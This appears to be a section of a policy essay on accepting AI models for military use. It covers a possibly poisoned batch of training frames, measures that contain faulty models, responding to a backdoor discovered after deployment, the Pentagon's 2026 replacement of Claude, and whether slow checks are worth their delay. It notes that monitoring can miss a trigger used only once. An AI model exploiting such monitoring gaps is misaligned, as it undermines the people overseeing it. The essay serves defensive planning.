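The detector has passed its checks except for one batch of 3,000 night frames from an ally, which has lost the record of who labeled them and why. The vehicles in the frames are only a few pixels wide, so the army's experts can't tell from the pictures whether the labels are right.

Fine-tuning the detector takes only hours, so the contractor can train one version with the batch and another without it. Suppose both find 92% of tanks by day, but at night the version with the batch finds 80% and the other finds 65%. The batch evidently contains many correct labels, but the higher score does not rule out sabotage, since the test frames may not contain the trigger.

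For daytime use, the official should accept the version trained without the batch. At night, the army could use the version trained with the batch to show an analyst where to look more closely, but not to direct a weapon. The drone crew should keep watching the video, because an analyst who looks only where the detector points will miss any tank that a backdoor hides. The contractor can replace the doubtful batch after the army films its own vehicles at night.

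### Limiting the damage from an uncertain component

Both verdicts depend on measures that limit what a faulty model can do. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | What it prevents or reveals | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The model sending an order or aiming a weapon by itself | A person who approves bad output without reading it |
| Isolation from networks | Stolen data leaving, or commands arriving, over the internet | Triggers inside captured documents; false or incomplete answers |
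| Second model from a different source | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models learned from the same data or ancestor |
| Monitoring in use | Falling accuracy, and some active triggers | A trigger used once, with harm done before anyone reacts |

Restricted permissions make a system less useful. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official who estimated that work taking four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official also complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The official's experience explains why users press for wider permissions.

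Running a second model alongside the first gives analysts disagreements to settle. If two detectors are each wrong on 5% of frames, independently, exactly one of them is wrong on $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%, of frames, which is about 950 disagreements in every 10,000 frames. Two language models will word their summaries differently even when they agree on the facts, so the army should have them list specific facts, such as enemy units and positions, and compare the lists.

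Courtney points out that a department manual already requires programs to detect and respond to changes in performance after deployment. He recommends automatic monitoring and a yearly update of the assurance case. These measures work well for gradual problems, such as new camouflage that the detector fails to recognize, but they might miss a backdoor that hides one column of tanks on one morning, because it would barely change the detector's average accuracy.

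### Responding to a late discovery

Suppose that eight months after acceptance, the maker of the detector's base vision model announces that an employee put a backdoor in it. The army should then take these steps:

1. **Find.** Search the AI-BOMs for the model and everything derived from it, then ask contractors about products that use it indirectly. The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* gave contractors similar advice about tools built on top of Claude.
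2. **Suspend.** Stop the most dangerous uses within hours, starting with any link to a weapon. The officer on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a meeting. Crews go back to watching the video themselves.
3. **Preserve.** Keep the faulty weights, the logs and the recent inputs, which may show whether anyone used the trigger.
4. **Replace.** Install a fallback that the army has already approved, after checking that it does not share the faulty ancestor. An earlier version of the same detector probably does.
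5. **Retrain.** Start again from a clean base model and treat the result as a new delivery, with all the usual checks.
6. **Report.** Tell the authorizing official, every other program and ally with a copy, and anyone who acted on the detector's output. Analysts should review past decisions too, since removing the model does not correct a report it has already distorted.

The army has to prepare for these steps before it accepts the model. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, covers incident response plans in its self-assessment questions for AI projects. Contracts can also help, and guidance from the NSA and its allies suggests terms on audit rights and continuity of service, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

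### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic over usage limits, is the best public evidence of how long it takes to replace a model. The removal deadline moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
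| Chief information officer's memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Her second memo, 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors, 9 July | 1 September |

The department said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The statement came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his original deadline.

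Passing the order down took some of that time. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Contractors then had to find every use of Claude, which was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

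A source close to Palantir called installing another model "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but engineers had to disconnect each integration separately. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, because many of Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff deliberately delayed the replacement because they expected a settlement.

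Accounts conflict on when the department stopped using Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael said that the transition was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched "months ago". The BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran. Both could be true if that use was outside Maven. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on CNBC in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities". His answer was narrower than the October statement.

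No total cost appears to be public. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that replacing the models would be a "substantial cost" and that certifying a new system could take 12 to 18 months. But newer suppliers reported getting onto classified networks in under three months, down from 18 months or more, according to another Reuters report in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. It is unclear whether the department sped up its checks or reduced them.

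Users also lost time, and some went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. An army can reduce this danger by running both models on the same tasks before the switch and showing users the mistakes the new one makes.

The Pentagon could also keep using Claude safely enough to fight a war with it, which a buyer with a backdoored model could not do. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer could even grant exemptions past the deadline for critical work with "no viable alternative". An army that finds a real backdoor in its only targeting model has to decide within hours whether to keep using a compromised system or go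 without one.

### Whether heavy checks are worth the delay

In his January memo, Hegseth treated delay as the greater danger and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The argument has merit, because delaying the detector by a month for a test means losing any lives it would have saved in that month.

A rough calculation shows which checks are worth their delay. Suppose a check delays a system by $d$ days and a recall would be as bad as losing the system for $R$ days. Ignoring any harm the fault does before discovery, the check is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a recall by more than $d/R$. Setting $R$ at 220 days, the length of the Claude migration, overstates the loss and so favors checking, since the Pentagon did not lose the use of AI for all that time. Even so, a two-week search for backdoors would have to lower the chance of a recall by more than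 6 percentage points, which is impossible if only 1% of models have backdoors. A one-day check of the developer's name and lineage would have to lower it by only about half a point.

The cost of a recall therefore justifies the quick checks but not the slow ones. The reason to run slow checks is the harm a fault could do before anyone finds it, which is small for a staff assistant that looks up regulations and very large for a detector that directs weapons. The army could put the assistant into restricted use after the quick checks and finish the slow ones while officers work with it, but it should finish testing the detector before connecting it to a weapon.

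The Pentagon had to migrate off Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, which more testing would not have prevented. A second approved model and an up-to-date list of where Claude was in use would have shortened the migration. Michael himself called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake. An army with limited time should set up and test a fallback before adding another scanner that misses the same problems as its existing ones.
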